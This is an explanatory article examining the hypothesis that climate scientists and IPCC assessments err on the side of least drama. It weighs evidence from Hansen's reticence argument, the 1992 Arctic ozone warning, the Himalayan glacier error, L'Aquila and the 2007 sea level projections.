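# The argument that climate scientists err on the side of least drama

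## What does it mean to err on the side of least drama?

Erring on the side of least drama (least-drama bias, for short) is a proposed tendency among scientists to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and so to underestimate danger. *Climate change prediction* (Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) named the tendency. Its main example was climate science, in particular the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the subject for governments. In an assessment, a panel of experts judges the state of knowledge for policymakers by weighing published research, without presenting new findings.

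Brysse and colleagues wrote in 2013 that scientists are "biased not toward alarmism but rather the reverse: toward cautious estimates", and they defined caution as "erring on the side of less rather than more alarming predictions". A climate scientist who is cautious in this sense puts the danger lower than it probably is. Caution means nearly the opposite to an engineer, who would treat a bridge as weaker than it probably is.

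Least-drama bias also differs from ordinary scientific conservatism, the habit of keeping an accepted result until strong evidence overturns it. Climate sensitivity, for example, is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. If the accepted figure is 3°C, a merely conservative scientist will distrust a new estimate of 1.5°C about as much as one of 4.5°C, while a scientist with least-drama bias will distrust the higher figure more. Brysse and colleagues traced the bias to values that scientists prize, such as restraint and dispassion, and did not accuse anyone of dishonesty. They offered the idea as a hypothesis, allowed for individual exceptions, and suspected that the bias is stronger in groups writing assessments than in scientists working alone.

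Brysse and colleagues were responding to critics who had for two decades accused climate scientists of alarmism, often adding that the scientists exaggerated to win attention and research money. The accusation is still made. In May 2026 President Trump announced that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted that its projections were wrong; McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, replied that the IPCC had made no such admission and had not produced the scenario behind the projections. Brysse and colleagues reviewed published comparisons of IPCC projections with later measurements and reported more underestimates than overestimates. Their own claim needs more evidence than a rebuttal of the critics does, because if the projections had simply been accurate, the critics would be wrong but there would be no least-drama bias either.

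Earlier papers had made related arguments. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen used "scientific reticence" to describe his colleagues' reluctance to say publicly how serious they thought the threat from melting ice sheets was. In *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge* (2010), Freudenburg and Muselli argued that the pressure comes from outside science. If industry and its allies attack alarming findings harder than reassuring ones, the reassuring ones survive with less scrutiny, and the consensus drifts toward them even if every scientist involved is honest.

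Freudenburg and Muselli also tried to test this. They collected 137 articles about new climate findings from four American newspapers, covering selected months of 1998–2002 and 2008. In 117 of the articles the news was worse than the consensus of the time, in 15 it was about as expected, and in 5 it was better. They chose these newspapers because an earlier study had found their coverage tilted against the scientific consensus, which should have made the test harder to pass. But they say that science reporters, not the journalists who cover climate policy, commonly write the stories about new findings, so the tilt may not extend to the articles they counted. The count fits their hypothesis, but editors anywhere may prefer "worse than thought" to "about as expected", which could also produce this pattern.

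The 2013 paper came next, followed by a book, *Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, 2019), which the paper's four authors wrote with three others. *Discerning Experts* extended the inquiry to assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and sea level rise.

### How the IPCC writes and words a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 states now belong to it. It does no research of its own. According to the IPCC (2026), its authors are volunteers who assess the thousands of papers published each year. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts, and Working Group III ways to limit climate change. The IPCC published six full Assessment Reports between 1990 and 2023, and a seventh is under way.

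Governments are involved from the start. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, they agree on the outline and, along with observer organisations, nominate experts, from whom the panel's elected Bureau picks the authors. Outside experts review the authors' first draft. The authors then revise it and add a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers, and both experts and governments comment. After another revision, governments comment once more on the summary. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment, and authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts.

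At a final meeting, government delegates go through the summary line by line until they agree on it. The authors attend to make sure each change is consistent with the underlying chapters. Governments "accept" the chapters as a balanced account, in the IPCC's (2024) terms, without debating the sentences. So if delegates soften the findings, the summary should differ from the chapters, while any lean toward caution among the scientists would already be in the chapters. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of these meetings, ranks such summaries as the IPCC's most circulated products, so the summary matters more to most readers.

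Governments also control the IPCC's budget and timetable. After a deadlocked meeting in October, they agreed on the 2027 budget on 4 December 2026 but postponed talks on the timetable of the Seventh Assessment until March, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported.

The wording follows a code. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tied everyday words to ranges of probability:

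| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, expresses how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it, rather than a probability.

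"Likely" is weaker than it sounds. The Fifth Assessment projected that under very high emissions the world would be 4.3°C warmer by 2081–2100 than before industrialisation, with a "likely" range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C. There is up to a one-in-three chance that the warming falls outside that range, and the term does not specify how that chance is split between less warming and more.

The "very high emissions" in that example are an emissions scenario, a future path of greenhouse gas emissions that modellers assume, rather than forecast, and feed into climate models. Emissions produce a forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance, which scientists measure in watts per square metre. This scenario is called RCP8.5 because its forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Climate sensitivity determines how much warming a given forcing eventually causes. A projection can therefore be too low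 because people burned more coal than the scenario assumed or because the climate responded more strongly than the models did. Only the second kind of error is relevant to how scientists judge the climate itself.

The tail is the improbable, extreme end of a probability distribution. It can account for most of the expected damage even though it is unlikely. If there is a 95% chance of damage worth 1 unit and a 5% chance of damage worth 40, the expected damage is 0.95 + 2 = 2.95 units, and about two thirds of it comes from the less likely case.

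### False alarms and missed warnings

In statistics, a Type 1 error is concluding that an effect is real when it is not, and a Type 2 error is missing an effect that is real. Suppose a child has a stomach ache and the parents wonder whether it is appendicitis. If they drive to the hospital and it turns out to be indigestion, they have acted on a false alarm, which corresponds to a Type 1 error. If they stay at home and the appendix bursts, they have missed a warning, which corresponds to a Type 2 error.

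With the same evidence, scientists who guard more against false alarms will miss more real trends, and vice versa. Suppose a harmful trend exists and is twice the standard error of its measurement (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). A one-sided test that allows false alarms 5% of the time will miss this trend in about 36% of attempts. A test that allows them only 1% of the time will miss it in about 63%. More or better data can reduce both risks, but gathering them may take decades.

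Brysse and colleagues saw a version of least-drama bias in the custom of requiring 95% or even 99% confidence, because the custom guards against Type 1 errors but not Type 2 errors. The custom only partly fits that description, since a 95% threshold applies whether or not an effect is frightening. It holds back weak evidence for a process that cools the planet as much as for one that warms it. It favours reassurance only where the starting assumption is that no harm is occurring. If regulators presumed a chemical harmful until tests proved it safe, the same threshold would guard against missed warnings instead. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC takes a more nuanced approach than the textbook custom, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that a finding can be constructed to minimise either type of error, with a trade-off in what it emphasises.

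### Four claims that often run together

The claim that climate scientists hold back can mean that they say less than they believe, that research papers understate the data, that assessments understate the papers, or that assessments give sound central estimates but neglect unlikely, extreme outcomes. Any of these can be true while the rest are false. People most often support the claim by comparing old projections with later measurements, but this comparison can't show which version is true. A projection that was too low might reflect timid speech in meetings or timid analysis in journals, or it might equally be an honest mistake.

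Testing whether scientists say less than they believe requires knowing their private judgements. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said in a 2009 interview for Brysse and colleagues' project that scientists' best guesses for many IPCC scenarios had been worse than the published figures. This is direct testimony, but it is one man's report of what other people thought. Anonymous surveys would be better evidence, and estimates written down before a group starts talking would be better still. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggested that IPCC authors record such estimates, though as a guard against overconfidence. Even a proven gap between private and public views would not settle which was closer to the truth.

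Testing the claim that papers understate the data requires a different comparison. Independent researchers could reanalyse the same measurements or compare submitted manuscripts with the published versions. They could also check whether estimates keep shifting in the alarming direction as the data improve. Hansen believed from experience that journals more readily accept papers "larded with caveats", but he had no count to support this. Publication also creates pressure towards more dramatic results, because journals prefer a finding to a non-finding, as Freudenburg and Muselli noted, and a striking result is easier to publish than a confirmation.

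The easiest of these questions to study is whether assessments understate the papers, because the record is public. Once a report is out, the IPCC releases the earlier drafts with every reviewer's comment and every reply, so researchers can check whether a sentence grew milder from draft to draft. They have to compare the assessment with papers that its authors could have used. In the standard example, the Fourth Assessment of 2007 gave a range for sea level rise that left out any future acceleration in the ice sheets' flow, but some of the research that suggested a larger rise had not yet passed peer review or came out after the deadline.

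An assessment could neglect the unlikely extremes and still have a perfect record on everything else. Brysse and colleagues pointed to a large 2005 modelling experiment that put the probability of climate sensitivity exceeding 8°C at nearly 5%. The Fourth Assessment, they wrote, did little to pursue what so high a value would mean. For quantities that scientists can measure repeatedly, ranges meant to capture the truth 90% of the time should miss about one outcome in ten, and a surplus of misses on the dangerous side would suggest that the estimates lean towards less drama. Climate sensitivity has only one true value, so researchers cannot test it this way. They have to compare how much modelling and how many pages an assessment devotes to the high end with the probability its authors assigned to it.

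## Why would scientists fear a false alarm more than a missed one?

Hansen, who led NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, began thinking about scientific reticence because of a lawsuit. Car manufacturers were challenging California's emissions rules, and their lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen could not think of one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets in conversations and e-mails with people in the field. He wrote his 2007 paper to explain why they did not voice that concern in public.

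Hansen's oldest example was John Mercer, a glaciologist who suggested in 1978 that warming from fossil fuels could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, though it was not obvious then who was right. He believed the cautious scientists also won more research money, and he called this the "John Mercer effect".

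James Hansen thought he had lost research funding because of a paper he published with six colleagues in 1981, which predicted that global warming would stand out from natural variability in the 1990s. Hansen (2017) recalls in *Scientific Reticence* that a NASA grant of $230,000 a year supported the work. By his account, the Department of Energy broke a promise to continue the funding when it took over the field, and its managers cited published criticisms of the paper. The department may simply have found those criticisms convincing. The paper also brought Hansen rewards, including a front-page report in the *New York Times* and his first invitation to testify to Congress.

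His best evidence comes from a scientific conference in Amherst, Massachusetts. In 1988 Hansen had told the Senate that greenhouse gases were already warming the planet. The next year the journalist Richard Kerr reported on the conference in an article titled "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". One participant told Kerr that in a secret ballot most people there would say the greenhouse warming was "probably there". Another was bothered that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". So the participants disagreed with Hansen partly about what a scientist should say in public.

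In *When it's right to be reticent*, the science writer Philip Ball (2007) argued that Hansen's colleagues had been right to hold back. In 1989 it was too early to rule out natural variability, he said, and Hansen "could just as easily have been wrong". That phrase is hard to reconcile with the secret-ballot remark, since people who think a claim is probably true don't think it is just as likely to be false. But Ball is right that a scientist can privately believe a claim and still think the evidence too weak to announce it as a finding. A senator who hears nothing, however, cannot tell whether scientists think the claim is probably true but can't yet show it, or think it is probably false.

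Hansen also suggested a psychological cause. He wrote that the worry about "crying wolf" is more immediate than the worry about "fiddling while Rome burns", and linked this to the preference for immediate over delayed rewards. Suppose both mistakes would embarrass a scientist equally, but a false alarm would come to light within months and a missed warning only after 30 years. If she discounts the future at 5% a year, the later embarrassment weighs less than a quarter as much as the earlier one (1 ÷ 1.05³⁰ ≈ 0.23). This reasoning fits short-range forecasts best. For forecasts of sea level in 2100, errors in either direction will come to light at the same time, although critics can call a forecast alarmist the day it appears.

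Brysse and colleagues also objected to Hansen's remark that scientists can stay in a "comfort zone" where they need not worry about being proved slightly wrong. A fear of being wrong would apply equally to estimates that are too high and too low, so it cannot explain errors that mostly go one way. Scientists must therefore be avoiding one particular kind of error, "the wrong of over-prediction". They credited Hansen with a similar idea in a 2009 book, but the "crying wolf" passage was already in the published 2007 article, so their correction applies to his "comfort zone" remark and not to his whole argument.

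They made the same objection to the economist Ross Garnaut, who had suggested that scientists dislike straying far from their colleagues' average. They argued that this should produce estimates both above and below the true value. But if the average starts out too low, the estimates can all be too low. Suppose the true value is 4, the accepted value is 3, and each new round of research closes half of the remaining gap. The estimates will be 3.5, 3.75, 3.875 and so on, always too low, even though nobody involved dislikes alarming results. Slow updating would also keep estimates too high for years when scientists had at first overestimated a quantity, so researchers would need to compare many quantities to distinguish it from a dislike of drama.

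### Habits inside science

Brysse and colleagues traced the bias to values that include dispassion and "organised skepticism", the sociologist Robert Merton's name for scientists' shared duty to doubt every new claim. A very large rise in sea level is frightening, and scientists tend to feel that an emotional response has no place in their work. They may then demand stronger evidence for a frightening result without noticing. Careers in science also depend on reputation, and a scientist who sounds excitable risks losing the trust of peers. Brysse and colleagues wondered whether sounding excitable harms women more than men, since there is an old prejudice that women are emotional, but they left the question to future research.

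Geologists have a further reason to distrust catastrophes. In the early 19th century they argued over whether sudden upheavals had shaped the Earth or whether slow processes such as erosion could explain everything. Charles Lyell championed the gradual view, which prevailed, and Darwin's success later seemed to confirm it. Geologists came to associate catastrophes with miracles and Noah's flood, and mostly dismissed them as unscientific.

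The debate in the 1980s and 1990s over whether a giant meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs provides a test case without political pressure. No industry stood to lose from the answer, yet many palaeontologists resisted the idea. One of them, Dale Russell, wrote in 1982 that a colleague faced with a catastrophic explanation would probably prefer whichever hypothesis fitted the data and satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". Stephen Jay Gould, who accepted the impact early, complained that his colleagues treated gradual change as part of the definition of science.

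The response to the impact hypothesis shows that scientists can resist a dramatic idea when no one is lobbying them, but it is less clear that they resisted because the idea was dramatic. The hypothesis was also new, and ordinary scientific conservatism predicts resistance to anything new. Brysse and colleagues quote Anthony Hallam, a prominent opponent, as evidence of a distaste for catastrophe, but in that passage he objects that causes in outer space are unfamiliar and that independent evidence for them is "much harder to find". A better test would compare the impact hypothesis with an equally novel but undramatic one. Brysse and colleagues also acknowledge that physicists and chemists do not share geology's history, so for them the explanation has to rest on the general norms of science.

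### Attacks from outside

The asymmetry of challenge can lead scientists to underestimate a danger even if they don't dislike drama. Suppose 10 studies of a possible danger have alarming results and 10 have reassuring ones, and three in each group contain a serious mistake. An industry that dislikes the alarming results pays experts to examine them, and they find all three mistakes. Nobody examines the reassuring studies as closely, so only one of their mistakes is found. A fair-minded reviewer now sees seven alarming studies and nine reassuring ones, and concludes that the danger is smaller than it first appeared, even though all the experts' criticisms were correct. Freudenburg and Muselli added that scientists' wish to be fair makes this worse, because it makes them readier to accept views that have been challenged less.

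The argument's main precedent was the historian Paul Hirt's research on logging in American public forests. Timber companies, often allied with the US Forest Service, supported research that found high rates of logging to be sustainable and hired skilled experts to attack research that did not. No one challenged the optimistic estimates with comparable force. According to Hirt, the accepted estimates of sustainable logging were more than twice what later work found credible. He called this a "conspiracy of optimism", though he stressed that the scientists may have believed their estimates were the best they could produce.

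The Forest Service was both a leading authority on the forests and an ally of the companies, whereas opponents of climate science have mostly worked from think tanks and published little in peer-reviewed journals, as Freudenburg and Muselli themselves report. Their attacks have reached scientists mainly through newspapers and politics, but can still have an effect. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, told Brysse and colleagues that industry had "absolutely vilified" Ben Santer, who led the chapter of the 1995 report that attributed warming to human activity. Harris thought this had made later authors more careful about what they wrote.

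Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Seepage* that scientists had absorbed their opponents' way of framing the subject. For example, contrarians used the "pause" or "hiatus", a period of slower surface warming after 1998, to argue that global warming had stopped. Climate scientists then adopted the word in their own papers, although earlier fluctuations in the rate of warming had not been given a special name. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested three psychological reasons. Scientists who know that others see them as alarmists may overcompensate to avoid confirming the stereotype. They may wrongly believe that most of their colleagues take the contrarian argument seriously. They may also underestimate how much public argument affects them, because people tend to think that persuasion works mainly on others.

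Seepage is difficult to distinguish from legitimate interest. A slowdown that models had not predicted is reasonable to study, whoever noticed it first. In 2016 a group of climate scientists argued in *Nature Climate Change* that the slowdown had been real and worth explaining. The group included Santer and Michael Mann, both frequent targets of attacks. Years of abuse may have influenced them without their knowledge, but if the seepage theory can explain their position that way, it would be hard to refute.

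Brysse and colleagues doubted that outside attacks could be the main cause of scientists' caution. The fiercest attacks came in the United States, while the IPCC draws its authors from around the world, and some scientists respond to pressure by defending their claims more firmly. They thought the attacks mattered because they reinforced scientists' own cautious instincts. A scientist who would defend a bold claim against an oil company may be less willing to do so if the claim already makes her uncomfortable.

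### The reputation trap

Fear for their reputations can also keep scientists from studying a question at all. The philosopher Huw Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, called this a "reputation trap". In 2012 Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and others were planning a Cambridge research centre on risks to humanity's survival, and Price remarked that some of the topics seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be going unexamined because they seemed flakey.

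Price's main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful energy near room temperature. Two chemists announced it in 1989, but other laboratories failed to reproduce their results. Price argues that later evidence had no chance of a hearing, because the failed replications had led scientists to regard the field as pseudoscience and ignore new experiments. Anyone who looked at the new results with an open mind risked their own reputation. He grants that such traps are often useful, because they spare scientists from chasing every strange idea. He objects to them when investigating a false lead takes little effort and ignoring a true one could do great harm, and he thinks that some catastrophic risks are of this type.

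His own example shows how hard it is to recognise those cases. In 2015 Price was impressed by reports about a cold-fusion reactor built by an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, and thought the field was on its way into the mainstream. Two years later he attended a demonstration in Stockholm, which gave him little confidence. Cold fusion would have been wonderful news, so the trap catches hopeful unorthodox claims as well as frightening ones. It contributes to least-drama bias only where the frightening possibilities are also unorthodox, which was truer of Mercer's warning in 1978 than it is of global warming today.

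### The Arctic ozone warning of 1992

Brysse and colleagues' main example of the harm a false alarm can do is NASA's warning of an ozone hole over the Arctic. Ozone in the stratosphere shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Chlorine from industrial chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) can destroy it, but most of that chlorine is normally bound up in harmless compounds. When polar air cools below about −78°C, thin clouds form, and reactions on their icy particles free the chlorine. Returning sunlight then drives a cycle in which the chlorine, as chlorine monoxide, repeatedly destroys ozone. Severe losses therefore require cold that lasts until there is enough sun. Antarctica usually has such cold, which is why an ozone hole had already appeared there, but Arctic winters are milder.

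In January 1992 a NASA-led expedition flew a research plane from Maine into the mass of cold air around the North Pole. It found up to 1,500 parts per trillion of chlorine monoxide, compared with about 20 in a normal summer at middle latitudes, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (1992). Nobody had measured a higher level at either pole. Over large areas, there was enough chlorine monoxide to destroy at least 1% of the ozone per day. Satellite readings showed high levels of it as far south as London and Moscow.

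According to a NASA history of the episode (2023), the expedition's leaders debated at the start of February whether to wait two months, until the end of the mission, before saying anything. Some researchers urged caution, but if the fears were right, a hole would by then have harmed people who had not been warned. Under a rule from 1989, anything the scientists were still arguing about did not belong in a press release, but NASA did not apply the rule this time. On 3 February Michael Kurylo and James Anderson, who led the expedition, told reporters that a northern ozone hole was increasingly likely and that 30% of the ozone could be gone by March. "Everyone should be alarmed about this," Kurylo said.

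Politicians acted within days. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to speed up the end of CFC production, and on 11 February President George H. W. Bush brought the American deadline forward from 2000 to the end of 1995. Al Gore, then a senator, talked of an ozone hole over Kennebunkport, Maine, where Bush had a summer home. NASA had never predicted one there, but many people later blamed the agency for the claim.

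No hole appeared. The Arctic was cold enough for the clouds to form over a period of 39 days, compared with 68 in an average winter, and in February chlorine monoxide fell to less than half its January peak. Brysse and colleagues attribute the hole's absence to an unexpectedly warm late winter. But the American Institute of Physics reported that the cold had broken in mid-January, more than two weeks before the news conference, which makes the failed forecast look less like bad luck. The chemistry behind the forecast was sound. It failed because of the weather, and meteorologists at NASA and at NOAA, the federal agency for weather and the oceans, felt that the chemists who dominated the project had ignored their doubts. Still, the alarm had some basis, since the expedition found that about 20% of the ozone had been lost at altitudes of 16 to 17 km.

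When NASA announced on 30 April that there had been no hole, conservative newspapers attacked the agency. The *Washington Times* ran a column headlined "NASA Cries Wolf on Ozone" and accused NASA of doing politics under the name of science, while the *Wall Street Journal* called the reversal "another blow to the credibility of the space agency". *The Hole Story*, a 1992 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, described the Senate as "spooked by NASA". Scientists criticized the agency too, some of them before the announcement. Melvyn Shapiro, a NOAA meteorologist, spoke of "Chicken Little research" and said the issue was "purely money". NOAA colleagues who worked with NASA on ozone demanded and got an apology from him.

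Brysse and colleagues conclude that the experience made NASA more cautious, and they quote a spokesman who said there would be no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". The timing weakens this evidence. According to NASA's history, the spokesman said this before the April announcement, when some team members wanted to publish an interim report with the newer findings, which were reassuring. In this instance, NASA's caution delayed good news.

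NASA's scientists showed some signs of greater care the following year. The stratosphere stayed cold through February 1993, and chlorine monoxide remained abundant into early March. JPL's *ozone destroying chlorine exist longer this year than last* (1993) reported that the lead scientist for the satellite instrument said only that "we do not see an obvious Arctic ozone hole" and that the low ozone readings raised a question. But the agency's scientists kept giving warnings. In 1998 researchers from NASA and Columbia University predicted that greenhouse gases would help to open an Arctic ozone hole within decades. In early 2011, after a long cold spell, Arctic ozone loss was comparable to that of some Antarctic years.

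The episode shows that a false alarm can bring ridicule within three months, but it is weaker evidence that ridicule leads to lasting silence. The ridicule also has to be weighed against what the warning achieved, since the United States kept its earlier deadline for ending CFC production and a 1995 bill to postpone the ban failed.

### When reassurance brings the punishment

The IPCC had its own false alarm. In the Fourth Assessment's volume on impacts, published in 2007, the chapter on Asia gave the chance that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 as "very high". The date had no scientific basis. It came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. When the mistake became news in January 2010, the IPCC expressed regret. In March the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national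 science academies, to review the panel's procedures. That summer the council recommended changes to the IPCC's management and its handling of sources outside the scientific journals.

The same Assessment's low range for sea level rise prompted no such inquiry, although some scientists criticised it in journals and newspapers reported that the IPCC had "reduced" its forecast. This contrast fits the asymmetry that Brysse and colleagues describe, but the two cases also differed in how defensible the claims were. The glacier date was plainly false and had no proper source. The sea level range came with a statement that it excluded faster ice flow, and the IPCC could defend it as the best estimate possible with the available models. An inquiry into a citation error is also easier to justify than one into a judgement call. A fair comparison would need a reassuring claim that was just as badly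 sourced.

The glacier mistake is also a problem for the theory. If scientists demand more evidence for alarming claims, someone should have stopped this one. Reviewers did question it before publication, but it stayed in the report, where it drew heavier scrutiny from outsiders. The IPCC corrected it almost three years after publication.

In Italy, people were punished after giving too little warning of an earthquake. A government commission of experts met in L'Aquila on 31 March 2009, after small tremors had shaken the city for months. A local technician had been predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas, and officials wanted to calm the public. In a television interview, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, said the tremors were favourable because they released energy, which seismologists do not believe. He also agreed when a reporter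 suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some relatives said the victims had stayed indoors because of the reassurance.

In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015. No climate scientist has faced anything comparable for a false alarm, so it can't be a general rule that society punishes false alarms more harshly than missed warnings.

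Experts seem to have more to fear from a missed warning when people can trace the harm to their words. At L'Aquila the earthquake came six days after the meeting, and the victims' families could name the people who had reassured them. If an assessment underestimates sea level rise, the damage will be spread over decades and many coastlines, and most of its authors will have retired or died. Climate scientists therefore have less to fear from missed warnings than seismologists do, even if the eventual harm is greater. By the same reasoning, experts who advise on dangers that strike quickly may have good reason to exaggerate them.

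### Rewards for drama

A scientist may also gain from raising the alarm. In 1983 the climate scientist S. I. Rasool, responding to Hansen's 1981 paper, suggested that some researchers stressed the worst case to get the attention of the people who controlled funding. Shapiro said much the same about ozone. Hansen believed that funding instead went to those who stressed uncertainty and the need for more research. Both could be right, because an alarming problem can attract money to a whole field while the managers who distribute it prefer applicants who will not cause them political trouble. Hansen allowed for this in 2007 when he wrote that drawing attention to the danger may have helped the field but "surely did not help individuals like Mercer".

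Journals prefer striking results. This can favour reassuring papers once an alarming view has become the consensus, because they are then more surprising than alarming ones.

Editors can also resist dramatic wording. In *Dangerous Scientific Reticence*, James Hansen (2016) described two disputes over the word "dangerous". An editorial board member at one journal called the word "normative", meaning that it expressed a value judgement, and Hansen and his co-authors took their paper elsewhere, which delayed publication by a year. At another journal, they had to change a title to say that 2°C of warming "could be dangerous" rather than that it is dangerous. The research was published in both cases. The editors objected to an evaluative word, not to the numbers, so the disputes are evidence of restraint in how scientists describe a danger, not in how large they estimate it to be.

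These rewards go mainly to individuals. A researcher whose striking paper reaches the front pages gets the credit personally, as Hansen did in 1981. Someone who argues for a striking sentence in an IPCC chapter shares any credit with dozens of co-authors, and if the sentence is wrong, it embarrasses all of them. So the same scientist might have reason to be bold in a paper and cautious in an assessment.

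## How does a consensus procedure change what experts say?

The main example of a cautious assessment is the sea level projection in the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report of 2007. The report projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century but left out any future acceleration in the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets.

### Why the flow of ice mattered

An ice sheet loses ice when its surface melts and when its glaciers flow into the sea. Scientists can estimate surface melting fairly well from the temperature. The flow is harder to predict because it depends on what holds the ice back. Many Antarctic glaciers end in an ice shelf, a floating extension that presses against the sides of a bay and slows the ice behind it. Melting a shelf barely raises sea level because it already floats. But once the shelf is gone, the glaciers behind it can speed up and carry more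 ice off the land.

Scientists had recently seen glaciers speed up as they lost floating ice. In early 2002, a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up in about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it then flowed faster. According to the IPCC (2007), Greenland's Jakobshavn Glacier also accelerated after losing its floating tongue. In West Antarctica, several glaciers flowing into the Amundsen Sea sped up as the water melted their shelves from below, and within a few years the acceleration had reached up to 150 km inland.

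The West Antarctic ice sheet is vulnerable because most of its inland ice rests on ground below sea level. If the ice thins enough, it floats, and the grounding line, where the ice lifts off the bed, retreats inland. This reduces friction, so the ice flows and thins faster. The sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres, although even the fastest conceivable collapse would take hundreds of years.

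*Antarctica and the IPCC* noted that no computer model of the time could simulate the break-up of the Peninsula's ice shelves or the glacier acceleration that followed. In its Third Assessment, in 2001, the IPCC had judged a rapid acceleration very unlikely before 2100. The new observations undermined that judgement but did not show that a collapse had begun. Most of West Antarctica's ice leaves through two very large shelves, the Ross and the Ronne-Filchner, and the ice streams that feed them were thickening or close to balance. In simulations of one of the accelerating glaciers, the extra contribution to sea level faded over a few decades.

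### The range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres

Brysse and colleagues describe four options the authors had. They could have used the existing models and explained their faults. They could have made several rough estimates by simpler methods and published them all, with comments on how far to trust each. They could have calculated everything except faster flow and called the result a probable lower bound. They chose the fourth option, which was to do that same calculation but present the result as their projected range, with a note on what it excluded.

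The calculation added up the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of mountain glaciers, and melting and snowfall on the surface of the ice sheets. For ice-sheet flow, the authors assumed that the ice loss they attributed to recent acceleration, based on measurements from 1993 to 2003, would continue unchanged. They therefore included some effect of faster flow, but no further increase.

The 0.18 metres was the bottom of the range for the lowest emissions scenario, and the 0.59 metres was the top of the range for the highest. Each range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the climate models' results. That spread measures how much the models disagreed, so it could not reveal a gap they all shared.

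The authors also tried other assumptions. If the recent acceleration was a temporary adjustment that would fade over about a century, the projected rise would be 0.02 metres smaller. If it was a response to warming and grew as the world warmed, the upper ends of the ranges would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher, so an upper end of 0.59 metres would become almost 0.8 metres. For Antarctica, they calculated a rough limit by assuming that all 270,000 square kilometres of fast-flowing ice without a large shelf in front of it thinned by 2 metres a year. That would raise the sea by an extra 1.5 millimetres a year, or 15 centimetres in a century. The authors had numbers for faster flow, but did not trust them enough to include them in the main range. Instead, they warned that "larger values cannot be excluded", a caveat that GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* reproduces beside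 the figures.

Observations of ice had become more worrying since 2001, yet the top of the published range had come down. The IPCC attributed the narrower ranges mainly to better information about some of the contributions. That can be true, but a reader comparing the two reports would have concluded that the worst case had become milder.

In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers then fix on its number. They wrote that the summary of the physical science did not mention the West Antarctic ice sheet. Solomon, Alley and colleagues replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (January 2008) that the criticism was misleading, and pointed to the written warnings in the summary. Oppenheimer's group answered in *Response* (2008) that readers notice numbers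 and easily ignore the qualifications, and that people were already citing 59 centimetres as the maximum sea level rise.

The two sides agreed about what the models lacked but disagreed about whether a written caveat can correct a numerical estimate. In an interview with Peck (2007), *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, Michael Oppenheimer gave the example of Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish writer who thinks people exaggerate the dangers of climate change. Lomborg was touring the United States and quoting the IPCC's range to argue that sea level rise was no big deal. The report also warned about ice sheets, but Oppenheimer complained that the IPCC "doesn't say the two things at once".

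### How the writing group decided

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to reconstruct the decision. The report's writers agreed that the earlier consensus on West Antarctica had broken down mainly because of new data. But the IPCC had also appointed new writing teams and rearranged the chapters, and the report was attracting more attention than earlier ones. O'Reilly and colleagues concluded that these changes made the uncertainty look even greater and made it harder to agree on a projection.

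Other authors in the same Assessment handled disagreement differently. Those who assessed climate sensitivity published the full spread of plausible values, with probabilities. Working Group II had medium confidence that 1–4°C of warming would melt at least part of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly the West Antarctic one, over centuries to millennia, raising sea level by 4 to 6 metres or more. The IPCC's rules therefore allowed wide or uncertain ranges. But the sea level authors had less research to draw on, since there were many published estimates of climate sensitivity and very few of faster ice flow.

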